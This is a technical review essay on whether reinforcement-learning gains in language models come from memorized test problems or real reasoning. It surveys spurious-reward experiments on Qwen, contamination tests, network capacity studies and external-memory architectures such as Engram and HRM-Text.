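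Only some of the flagged solutions involved recall. About 60% of the chemistry solutions proposed an answer, often from memory, and then checked it. About 66% of the physics solutions asserted a formula without deriving it, but a model can guess a formula from its units instead of remembering it. About a quarter of the mathematics solutions searched numerically, tried out candidates or extended a pattern, none of which requires a stored answer.

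To test whether the models could have derived the answers, Ren and colleagues also told three models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. With the strictest instruction, flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The models mostly declined instead of finding a proper derivation, so they had been using shortcuts on problems they could not otherwise solve. In competition mathematics, however, one version of the instruction raised the share of correct, unflagged answers from 51.9% to 56.2%. The models had apparently been using shortcuts on some of those problems even though they could derive the answers.

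Ren and colleagues conjecture, without making a causal claim, that reinforcement learning encourages these shortcuts because a reward for the final answer favors guessing and checking over giving up. This fits the two-route illustration, in which recall gains most where derivation usually fails. But even without reinforcement learning, shortcuts would be more common on hard problems, since a model that can't derive an answer has little else to try.

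Comparing successive versions of a model can't show whether reinforcement learning strengthens recall or derivation, because developers change many things between versions. The share of flagged solutions fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. It fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8. A proper test would train two copies of one model on the same problems, rewarding one for the final answer alone and the other for both the answer and the method.

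## Whether recall explains the gains reported for Qwen models

Much of the early research on reinforcement learning for reasoning used Alibaba's Qwen models, which anyone can download. That began to look like a problem when *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that one of these models got much better at a mathematics test even when a coin flip decided every reward. A coin flip carries no information about which answers are right, so the improvement had to come from something the model already had. Researchers have argued since about whether the model had memorized the test.

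### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and varied only the reward rule. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
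| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

The wrong-answer reward used only the training problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. Llama models and OLMo 2, a model with public training data, mostly stayed about the same or got worse when trained with the random and wrong-answer rewards.

Qwen's gains were also much smaller on newer problems. On the 2024 AIME, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, which is more recent than the training data of every model in the study, the rewards that ignored the true answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Memorization would produce this pattern, but each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a ten-point difference is only three problems.

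Shao and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that the gains came from the model using code more often. In 65% of its answers, the model wrote a short Python program and predicted the output, since it couldn't run the program. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in ordinary language. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training.

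Code can't fully explain the gains, because rewarding wrong answers raised accuracy on MATH-500 just as much when answers containing code were excluded. Using code doesn't rule out recall either, since the model could have memorized solutions in Python. But Shao and colleagues also report that the model kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't have done if it had stored only the answers.

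Under GRPO, random rewards push every kind of attempt up as often as down, so it is odd that they can favor code, or anything else. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. When a probability moves past either limit, clipping cancels the pushes that would take it further and keeps the ones that bring it back. A token that starts at 50% can move below 40% or above 60%, and clipping favors its return from either side. A token that starts at 90% can fall below 72% and recover, but its upper limit is 108%, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore never favors a push downward for that token, and over many rounds the model's most likely choices become even more likely.

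Without clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. In its 2026 ICML abstract, *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains mainly to clipping and says that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Completing test questions from memory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attributed the gains reported for Qwen models to contamination. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and counted how often it wrote the remaining 40% exactly. The table shows the percentage of exact completions.

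| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one case, the prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with the rest of the original question, which is how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama generated a different question about divisors. Hardly anyone could guess the original question from those few words, so Qwen must have memorized it.

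Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when shown 60% of their text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is weaker evidence that the model had memorized the answers, because it could have completed the question and then solved it. One problem, for example, comes down to counting the divisors of 24 other than 1, which is well within the model's ability. The test therefore shows that Qwen memorized many of the questions, but it can't show whether the model recalled the answers or derived them.

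### The chat template

Some of the reported gain came from a low starting score. Developers usually wrap a chat model's questions in a template, a fixed set of markers and instructions that separates the user's text from the model's. A base model has no training on dialogue in that format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official template sharply lowered the MATH-500 scores of its base models. When they repeated the experiment from *Spurious Rewards*, much of the apparent gain only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it had without the template.

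*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, reports that even an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over its default prompt, with no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including one by Shao's group, with official or standardized results and found discrepancies. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary on a company blog, subtracts about 15 points from each gain to allow for the low starting score. That leaves gains of roughly 15 points for correct rewards, 5 for random rewards and none for rewards given for boxed answers. These estimates are rough, but they make the result for random rewards much less impressive.

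The effect of the prompt still doesn't distinguish recall from skill. Without a template, a problem looks more like it would on a web page, where a solution often follows, so removing the template might help by making a stored solution easier to retrieve. It might equally help by removing unfamiliar markers that disrupt everything the model does.

### Arithmetic as a control

To test random rewards without contamination, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step or 700 ten-step expressions and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards steadily improved the model until it outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step expressions, and these gains largely disappeared on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers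 quickly ruined the model.

Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards work on MATH-500 because the test leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. They reason that if Qwen's mathematical strength were the cause, random rewards should also have worked on arithmetic. But the two experiments differ in other ways besides contamination.

The correct answers were often long decimals, which a model would almost never match exactly, so Wu and colleagues replaced the usual 1 or 0 with a graded reward:

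reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(absolute error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

If the right answer is 8,586 and the model answers 8,600, the absolute error is 14, which counts as 1, and the relative error is about 0.0016, so the reward is about 0.5. A reasonable estimate therefore earns about half the full reward here but nothing on MATH-500. The model was also trained and tested on the same kind of expression, while the MATH-500 experiments used a separate collection of mathematics problems for training.

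The most important difference between MATH-500 and 10-step arithmetic may be Qwen's confidence, which was high for its MATH-500 answers and much lower for the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues, like Shao's group, explain the random-reward gain through clipping, and note that clipping favors tokens that are already very likely. Memorization can make a model confident, but so can an easy new problem. A control with new problems that were as easy for Qwen as MATH-500 would have separated the effect of memorization from that of confidence.

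New competition problems are more like MATH-500 than arithmetic is, and the small gains on AIME 2025 support Wu and colleagues. But those problems are also harder, so the model is probably less confident there too. The results on Minerva, a set of 272 problems, are evidence against their explanation. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of them, yet *Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports the most dramatic changes under spurious rewards on Minerva and MATH-500. Either the completion test misses some kinds of memorization, or random rewards can produce large gains without memorization.

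Wu and colleagues also compared the model's answers before and after training with random rewards. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on arithmetic. They take this difference as a sign that the model was reciting on MATH-500. Recitation would produce such a difference, but arithmetic would probably score lower anyway, because one different intermediate result changes all the numbers after it.

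### Looking for recall inside the network

If random rewards trigger recall, researchers might be able to find it in the model's internal activity. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B at several points during training with wrong rewards. On MATH-500, the model's perplexity on the correct answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose.

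Yan and colleagues conclude that training created a shortcut from the problem to a stored answer and weakened the model's general grasp of language in the process, but the measurements could have another explanation. Answer perplexity falls whenever a model becomes more confident in the right answer, including when it has become better at working the answer out. GRPO trains a model on its own responses, never on the wording of the problems, so the model's predictions of that wording could get worse whether it is recalling answers or reasoning better.

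They then copied internal activity from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and checked whether the base model gave the right answer. Copying worked well up to layer 20 and much less well from layer 21 onward. From this and other measurements, they infer that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that the later layers adapt to the signal. Restoring the base model's weights in layers 18 to 20 of the trained model lowered accuracy on supposedly leaked MATH-500 problems from 98% to 86%.

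The weak point is the test for leakage, which counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Any problem that training had really taught the model to solve would get the same label. The labels also look unreliable because the base model scored 78% on the MATH-500 problems labeled as leaked, which it was supposed to have failed. Many of the failures behind those labels probably came from the prompt or from chance.

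Yan and colleagues also changed the strength of selected individual neurons in these layers. On the contaminated benchmarks, strengthening those in layer 18 raised accuracy by 4.4%, and weakening them lowered it by 3.8%. But the researchers had selected neurons partly because their output matched the correct answer, so strengthening them should help whether the model had recalled the answer or derived it.

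Their most useful result is an estimate of how many gains depend on the suspected circuit. A detector in layer 19 flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that went from wrong to right, and none of the 130 problems in AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. When they weakened the circuit on the flagged problems, the model lost 19 of its 128 gains, or 15%. The true share could be higher, since they only halved the activity of 50 neurons. Even so, the model kept the other 109 gains despite an intervention designed to remove recall.

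### Gains outside Qwen2.5-Math

The contamination argument would be weaker if random rewards also helped models that had not seen the test. Chen and colleagues' *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports gains in a Llama model and in QwQ-32B and concludes that contamination can't be the full explanation.

Neither model is a clean test of the contamination account. QwQ comes from the Qwen team. The Llama model is distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Chen and colleagues say that both its base model and R1 show signs of contamination on MATH-500. With clipping switched off, the distilled Llama model's score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, and training broke down around step 150. Ordinary Llama models get worse with random rewards. The failure of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to make similar gains is better evidence against the contamination account, because this smaller model had probably seen the same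 data. However, Shao's group had found that it did improve, only more slowly.

Chen and colleagues also dispute the role of clipping. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved without it and sometimes declined with it. They suggest instead that random rewards do less damage to strong models. For a group of G attempts, of which n are correct, they define the expected damage as

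damage = n × (G − n) ÷ G

With eight attempts, the damage is 2 when four are right and 0.875 when seven are right. This drop may explain why stronger models train more smoothly, but it can't explain an improvement. The formula measures how much credit correct attempts would have received from a correct reward, and under random rewards they receive none on average, however many there are. The damage is also 0.875 when only one attempt is right, so by this measure random rewards harm a very weak model as little as a strong one.

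Oertell, Zhan and colleagues blame the training algorithms. They found that with random rewards, GRPO and PPO, an older method that also uses clipping, could raise or lower a model's reasoning scores considerably. Two simpler methods, RLOO and REBEL, left performance flat unless the rewards were correct. GRPO favored options that started out more likely even in a simple choice problem without a language model. According to Chen and colleagues, the critique also attributes some of the reported gains to artifacts of evaluation, which is consistent with the template effect.

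If an algorithm strengthens likely behavior, contamination could still explain the gains, since a memorized solution is one kind of likely behavior. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that what matters is how well the model can already do the task, as measured by pass@k. But pass@k doesn't separate recall from derivation, so it doesn't settle whether recall explains the gains either.

The best evidence that random rewards can work without leaked answers comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (autumn 2026), in which Mao, Yu and colleagues trained saved versions of OLMo 2 on newly generated arithmetic word problems. One version, saved early in mid-training, scored 13.5% before reinforcement learning. Eight runs with random rewards raised its score by 26.8 points on average, and four of them ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

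In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. The model had no question to answer during this training, so it could not recall an answer. Its score on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, no run scored above 23%. The instruction must have been enough to draw out some general behavior, such as writing out steps or finishing with a number, which training then happened to strengthen.

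The average effect of random rewards varied widely across twelve model versions from mid-training, from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may only have become more reliable at producing answers it could already find. The finished OLMo 2 also gained little from random rewards on MATH-500 in the original study.

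Random rewards can raise scores without leaked answers. Recall may still account for part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, since Qwen had clearly memorized many of the questions. But changing the prompt alone raised the score by 15 to 19 points, most of the 21 points that random rewards added. The new prompt may also have made recall easier, and none of these experiments can show by how much.

### A deliberate leak

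All of the Qwen studies had to guess what was in the training data. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, created the contamination themselves. They continued pretraining two Qwen2.5 models and two Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, twice each on 25 billion tokens per run. In one run for each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test problems from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks.

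The leak raised scores sharply at first. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, the contaminated models had little or no consistent advantage over the clean ones. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions on the official training problems, which did not include the leaked ones, using either SFT or GRPO. The contaminated models regained an advantage, usually of 2 to 4 percentage points.

The leaked problems didn't appear during GRPO, so it never rewarded a leaked answer. Practice on similar problems probably made the faded material easier to retrieve, much as training on trivia questions improved recall of facts that the questions didn't cover.

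After SFT, the contaminated models had a larger advantage only on the leaked tests. After GRPO, they also did somewhat better on two related tests, GSMPlus and HumanEval, the latter being another set of Python tasks. As models got larger, the advantage became more specific to the leaked mathematics test with SFT and less specific with GRPO.

GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K problems, so it isn't really a clean test. But a model that only repeated stored answers should do worse on edited problems, and the contaminated models did better after GRPO. The advantage also appeared on HumanEval, which is more independent. The leaked problems may have helped partly because they were good training data. They also used the exact wording of the evaluation prompt, which gave the contaminated models extra practice with the test format.

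All of these differences are small relative to the uncertainty. Kocyigit and Yildirim calculate the margin of error for a difference as

margin = 1.96 × √(SE² of contaminated score + SE² of clean score)

where SE is the standard error. For two models that score about 60% on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the margin is about 3.7 points, as large as most of the gaps. The true margin from the choice of problems is probably smaller, because both models answer the same ones. But the formula leaves out the variation between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning. The fact that the advantage returned in nearly every comparison is more convincing than the size of any one gap.

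The experiment doesn't reproduce the conditions of the Qwen dispute either. It used correct rewards and found a gap of 4 points, while random rewards raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 by 21 points. Qwen may also have seen the MATH-500 problems many more times than the experiment's model saw its problems, and with several different solutions.

### Detecting contamination after reinforcement learning

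Kocyigit and Yildirim's results mean that a contaminated model can appear uncontaminated if researchers compare scores at the end of pretraining. After reinforcement learning, the score advantage is visible, but the usual signs of memorization are harder to interpret.

Most detectors of memorized test problems look for one of two signs. Some check whether a model assigns unusually high probability to a problem's text, especially its least predictable words. Others sample many answers and check whether they are unusually similar. Reinforcement learning tends to weaken both signs. It often makes a model's answers more uniform on all problems, so uniform answers no longer single out the memorized ones. It can also make the text of the problems less predictable to the model, as Yan and colleagues found for the full text of MATH-500, so a memorized problem may look like one the model hasn't seen.

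Partial-prompt tests are most informative when run on the base model, before any reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't do this when a company releases only the finished model. If the finished model shows no sign of memorization, that is weak evidence that its training data didn't include the test problems.

### What would settle the dispute

Settling the dispute requires an experiment that combines a known leak with random rewards. Researchers could randomly split a set of unpublished competition problems in half and add one half, with worked solutions, to a model's pretraining data. They would vary the number of copies from none to several hundred, then train each version once with correct rewards and once with random ones.

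If recall explains the gains, random rewards should raise scores mainly on the leaked half, and the gain should grow with the number of copies the model saw and shrink when researchers change the numbers in the problems. If random rewards instead strengthen a format or a habit such as writing code, both halves should improve about equally, and the model that saw no copies should improve too. The random split would make the halves equally difficult, whereas Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems could not match the difficulty of MATH-500.

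Each model would have to start from its best prompt, so that adapting to a template didn't count as learning. Each condition would also need many runs, because a single run could support either side. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the same model with the same kind of random reward sometimes gained more than 60 points and sometimes very little.

An easier test would use existing models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete the text of about half of the MATH-500 problems when given 60% of it. If the gains from random rewards are concentrated in those problems, after controlling for difficulty, recall is probably involved.

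The runs with correct rewards would also test whether recall takes the place of working out answers. If it does, the contaminated models should improve less than the clean ones on new problems. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, the contaminated models did slightly better on the related tests after GRPO, but they had seen only five copies of each leaked problem, and none of the problems used in GRPO had leaked.

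## Whether facts and reasoning compete for a network's capacity

Stored facts could also limit reasoning before reinforcement learning begins, by taking up parameters that reasoning could have used. This can happen only if a network has limited capacity and facts fill enough of it to affect reasoning.

### How much a network can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information networks store by training them on biographies of invented people. They chose each person's details at random, so they could calculate exactly how much information the biographies contained. A birth date with 67,200 possible values takes about 16 bits (log₂ 67,200). All of a person's details, which also include a birth city, university, major and employer, total about 48 bits.

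The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences of tokens, which have no pattern to learn. The more probability a network gives a sequence, the fewer bits it takes to write the sequence down with the network's help:

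bits stored = bits in the sequence − log₂(1 ÷ probability the network gives it)

A record of 100 coin flips contains 100 bits. If a trained network gives that record a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, it is missing only 20 bits, so it has stored the other 80. Morris and colleagues trained networks on larger and larger sets of sequences until the total number of stored bits stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

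These figures depend on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and got only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain less than that. Knowledge on this scale could fill most of a 7-billion-parameter network, but it would take up at most 0.7% of a network with a trillion parameters. The billion-parameter core that Karpathy proposes could hold 2 billion bits.

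Large networks can also run out of capacity, because there are so many obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a network would need about a trillion parameters to memorize every fact in the database Wikidata in 100 training passes over the data.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that useless text can displace useful facts. When junk made up seven eighths of the training text, networks trained on each useful fact 100 times stored about 20 times less useful knowledge. When every useful passage began with a special marker, similar to a website's name, that factor fell from 20 to 2. The networks therefore had room for most of the lost facts but had not prioritized them.

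General knowledge can also crowd out facts. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge takes up much of a network's capacity and leaves little for random facts. Morris and colleagues trained networks on ordinary text. As the datasets grew, the networks memorized specifics up to their capacity, then stored fewer of them and relied more on general patterns.

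### A very small network that generalized

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, tested facts and rules together in four networks. The networks had to memorize 50 capital cities and learn to add and subtract single digits. The arithmetic training data left out the four problems that combine 5 and 7, and Barron and White tested each of these ten times.

| Parameters | Missing problems, after arithmetic only | Capitals, after capitals only | Missing problems, after both | Capitals, after both |
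|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 | 40 of 40 | 8% | 0 of 40 | 2% |
| About 6,000 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 88% |
| About 21,000 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

Barron and White conclude that small networks have to learn rules because they can't store the examples, while larger ones memorize. The smallest network looks like a case of competition for capacity, because after training on both tasks it also got most of the ordinary additions wrong. But the larger networks had failed the missing problems even when trained without the capitals, so the capitals can't have displaced a rule in those networks. The largest had far more parameters than it needed for 50 capitals and 196 arithmetic problems.

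The evidence for a rule is also weak. When Barron and White gave the smallest network numbers up to 19, it got none of the new additions right and under 5% of the new subtractions. They tested each network every 250 steps and reported its best result, which favors a network whose accuracy fluctuates. The largest network had a learning rate a thousand times lower than the others'. A network of 2,000 parameters is half a million times smaller than Karpathy's proposed core, so the result may not apply to language models.

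### Common tasks and rare ones

However, *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments that larger networks were better at learning the rules behind rare tasks. Researchers at Stanford and the AI research company Goodfire led the study.

They began with a simplified network that has room for a fixed number of features, which are the patterns it uses to make predictions. They proved that the best such network keeps the features with the highest utility:

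utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature matters to the task

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the training data and another makes up 5%, and that within each task the features matter in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for only four features learns nothing about the rare task, but one with room for five also learns that task's best feature.

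A small network learns a little from each rare example, but updates from common examples erase what it learned before the next rare example arrives. A larger network soon fits the common tasks well, so they produce only weak updates and the network retains what it learned from the rare examples.

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks, a form of addition and a comparison based on a hidden ordering of 100 arbitrary tokens. When examples were rare, only the larger models learned the tasks, and they also succeeded on pairs of tokens absent from training. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often overlapped with what the model was learning about the comparison task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average overlap was close to zero.

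Capacity is therefore a constraint, but a network keeps both facts and methods according to how common and useful they are, so common examples of either can displace rare examples of the other. Removing common facts might help a small network learn rare kinds of reasoning, though Huang and colleagues didn't test this. Memory was also useful in their experiments, where the larger models could work out a rule because they retained earlier examples for longer.

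### Removing what few examples use

Researchers can also remove stored material from a finished model and see what else it loses. If the model can still reason as well as before, its reasoning didn't depend on that material. Only an improvement in reasoning would suggest that the material had been interfering with it.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, also from Goodfire, developed a method that needs no list of things to forget. It looks for directions in the weights, meaning sets of weights that change together in fixed proportions, and removes those that matter to few examples. The method has four steps:

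1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of text. For each weight matrix, record the signals that enter it and how changes in its output would affect the loss, which is the model's prediction error.
2. Use these records to estimate the curvature of each direction, or how sharply the average loss would rise if the weights moved that way.
3. Rank the directions and keep the most curved ones until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, which was 60% for the language model.
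4. Set the remaining, flatter directions to zero.

The estimate treats each direction as a pair of one input pattern and one output pattern, and multiplies their strengths to get the direction's curvature. With input strengths of 3 and 1 and output strengths of 2 and 1, the four curvatures are 6, 3, 2 and 1, which total 12. Keeping 60% of the total requires at least 7.2, so the method keeps the directions with curvatures of 6 and 3 and removes the other two.

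Changing the weights behind a mechanism that many examples share raises the loss on all of them, so the average loss has high curvature in that direction. Changing the weights that store one memorized passage can sharply raise the loss on that passage, but it hardly affects the average over millions of tokens, so the loss looks flat in that direction.

Merullo and colleagues edited three layers of OLMo 2 7B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, or of passages recited exactly.

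| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training text | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Reciting memorized historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Logical deduction with five objects | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| TriviaQA, with the relevant page in the prompt | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 |

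The edited model kept most of its logical reasoning ability but lost a third of its score on grade-school mathematics. Goodfire's summary, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, attributes the drop mostly to arithmetic errors. In one problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

These results make it look harder to remove knowledge and keep mathematics. The edited model might recover much of its score with a calculator, but Merullo and colleagues didn't test that, and a calculator wouldn't obviously help it count objects. They also can't tell whether the model had memorized its sums or used a precise mechanism that few other tasks need. If it had memorized them, a reasoning core would have to keep some of its memory. If it used such a mechanism, flat directions contain useful mechanisms as well as stored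 text, and a method that removes them all is too crude.

The edit also damaged recall of rare facts more than recall of common ones. Accuracy on questions about companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on questions about countries' largest cities barely changed. The method therefore separates widely used material from rarely used material, which only roughly corresponds to separating reasoning from knowledge.

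The improvement on true-or-false expressions is weak evidence that memory had been interfering with reasoning. In Merullo and colleagues' example, both versions of the model wrongly evaluate "False or not True" as true. The edited model then mistakenly replaces an "or" with an "and", which leads it to the right answer. Across the 27 reasoning tasks in the same collection, the average score fell from 49.9% to 47.5%.

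Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, instead removed a specified list of up to 332,036 facts. They changed the weights to disrupt the model's response to those facts as much as possible while limiting the effect on ordinary text. They report that reasoning survived "to a reasonable extent" and that the layers that store facts also affect reasoning.

Neither experiment fully tests whether facts and reasoning compete for capacity, because the models had already finished training. Deleting facts at that point frees capacity, but the network could use it for reasoning only after further training.

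### Keeping facts outside the network

A network that never stores facts can use that capacity for something else throughout training. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried this on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They used a language model to mark facts in the text and moved them to a database of 54.6 million entries. In "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", for example, they inserted a database query for Napoleon's birth date, followed by the result, before the date.

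Training then skipped the results when it calculated the loss:

loss = −sum of m × log p(token | preceding text)

Here m is 0 for a token that the database supplied and 1 for nearly every other token. The network therefore learned to query the database for Napoleon's birthday, but training did not reward it for predicting the value the database returned.

These networks predicted Wikipedia text better than ordinary networks of the same size. One with 382 million parameters matched the factual precision of Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times larger. On five tests of language understanding, they did about as well as the ordinary networks, so moving facts out did no harm, but the freed capacity brought no visible benefit either. The networks were small and the tests were meant to check general language ability, so a benefit to harder reasoning might not have shown up.

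The best evidence of a benefit comes from DeepSeek's Engram, a lookup table inside the model. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each. Both were mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many small sub-networks, called experts, for each token. The Engram model had 55 selectable experts instead of 72 and used the 5.7 billion parameters this freed for the table. Both models used 3.8 billion parameters per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

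At two points in the network, Engram uses the last two or three tokens to look up stored entries. A gate then reduces the influence of any entry that doesn't fit the context.

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| GSM8K | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 |
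| PopQA (facts about entities) | 19.2 | 19.4 |

The gain on BBH was larger than the gains on the trivia tests. Cheng and colleagues think the table saves work in the early layers. An ordinary model can take six layers to represent "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a person instead of a country. Engram helps with familiar phrases almost immediately, which leaves more layers for other things. Activity in the fifth layer of the model with Engram most resembled activity around the twelfth layer of the model without it.

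This is competition of a kind, but mainly over processing steps. The Engram model's scores on factual tests rose too, so it hadn't lost knowledge. The result therefore supports giving memory its own place in the network, but is little evidence about whether a model would reason better with fewer facts. In smaller models, giving the memory table 20–25% of the spare parameters worked best, and the advantage had disappeared at about 60%. Cheng and colleagues trained only one large model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

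### Less text is not the same as less knowledge

HRM-Text, a 1-billion-parameter model from Sapient Intelligence, seems closer to Karpathy's core. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained it on 40 billion different tokens, repeating some, for about $1,500. The model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing each token. The table compares its scores with those of two larger models and an ordinary network trained on the same kind of data with the same computing budget.

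| Model | Training tokens | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text 1B | 0.06 trillion | 84.5 | 56.2 | 60.7 |
| Ordinary network, 1B | 0.17 trillion | 75.1 | 48.4 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 trillion | 77.7 | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6 trillion | 75.5 | 40.0 | 65.8 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that a small model can learn to reason while memorizing fewer facts than usual, and that future systems could store facts separately. The scores show that strong results in mathematics don't require trillions of tokens. But the ordinary network also came close to Llama 3.2 3B in mathematics, so the data and the training method account for much of the efficiency.

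That data consisted entirely of instructions and responses, including large collections of mathematics problems with solutions. HRM-Text's training data was therefore far closer to these tests than general web pages are. The model was also trained on rewritten Wikipedia articles, and it beat Llama 3.2 3B on the knowledge-heavy MMLU. Wang and colleagues didn't vary the amount of factual material separately, so their results can't show whether memorizing facts had hindered reasoning.

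A check for overlapping strings of words found that contamination had a significant effect on only one test, which measured reading comprehension, and only in one of the check's two versions. The check could have missed reworded problems.

### When added memory gets in the way

A separate memory can still interfere with reasoning. *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added lookup memory to Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on biology and chemistry. Memory raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 46% to 53% on questions about laboratory protocols, but lowered it from 63% to 56% on a test of understanding molecules. It made no difference to how well the model put the steps of a protocol in order.

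Accuracy fell most when Bi and colleagues combined memory with fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B answered 60% of the protocol questions correctly after fine-tuning alone and 39% after fine-tuning with memory. They conclude that a retrieved association can supply a missing fact in one problem and disrupt sound reasoning in another. They got more consistent results by using features of each question to decide whether to consult the memory and how much weight to give it.

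Engram had its table from the start of training, whereas Bi and colleagues added memory to models already trained without it. That difference may explain some of the harm. Even so, moving facts out of the main network doesn't stop a model from using the wrong fact.

### The missing test with reinforcement learning

None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether a network with fewer stored facts would learn more from it. A network with more room for reasoning might succeed more often at the start of training and improve faster, unless it lacked the facts it needed.

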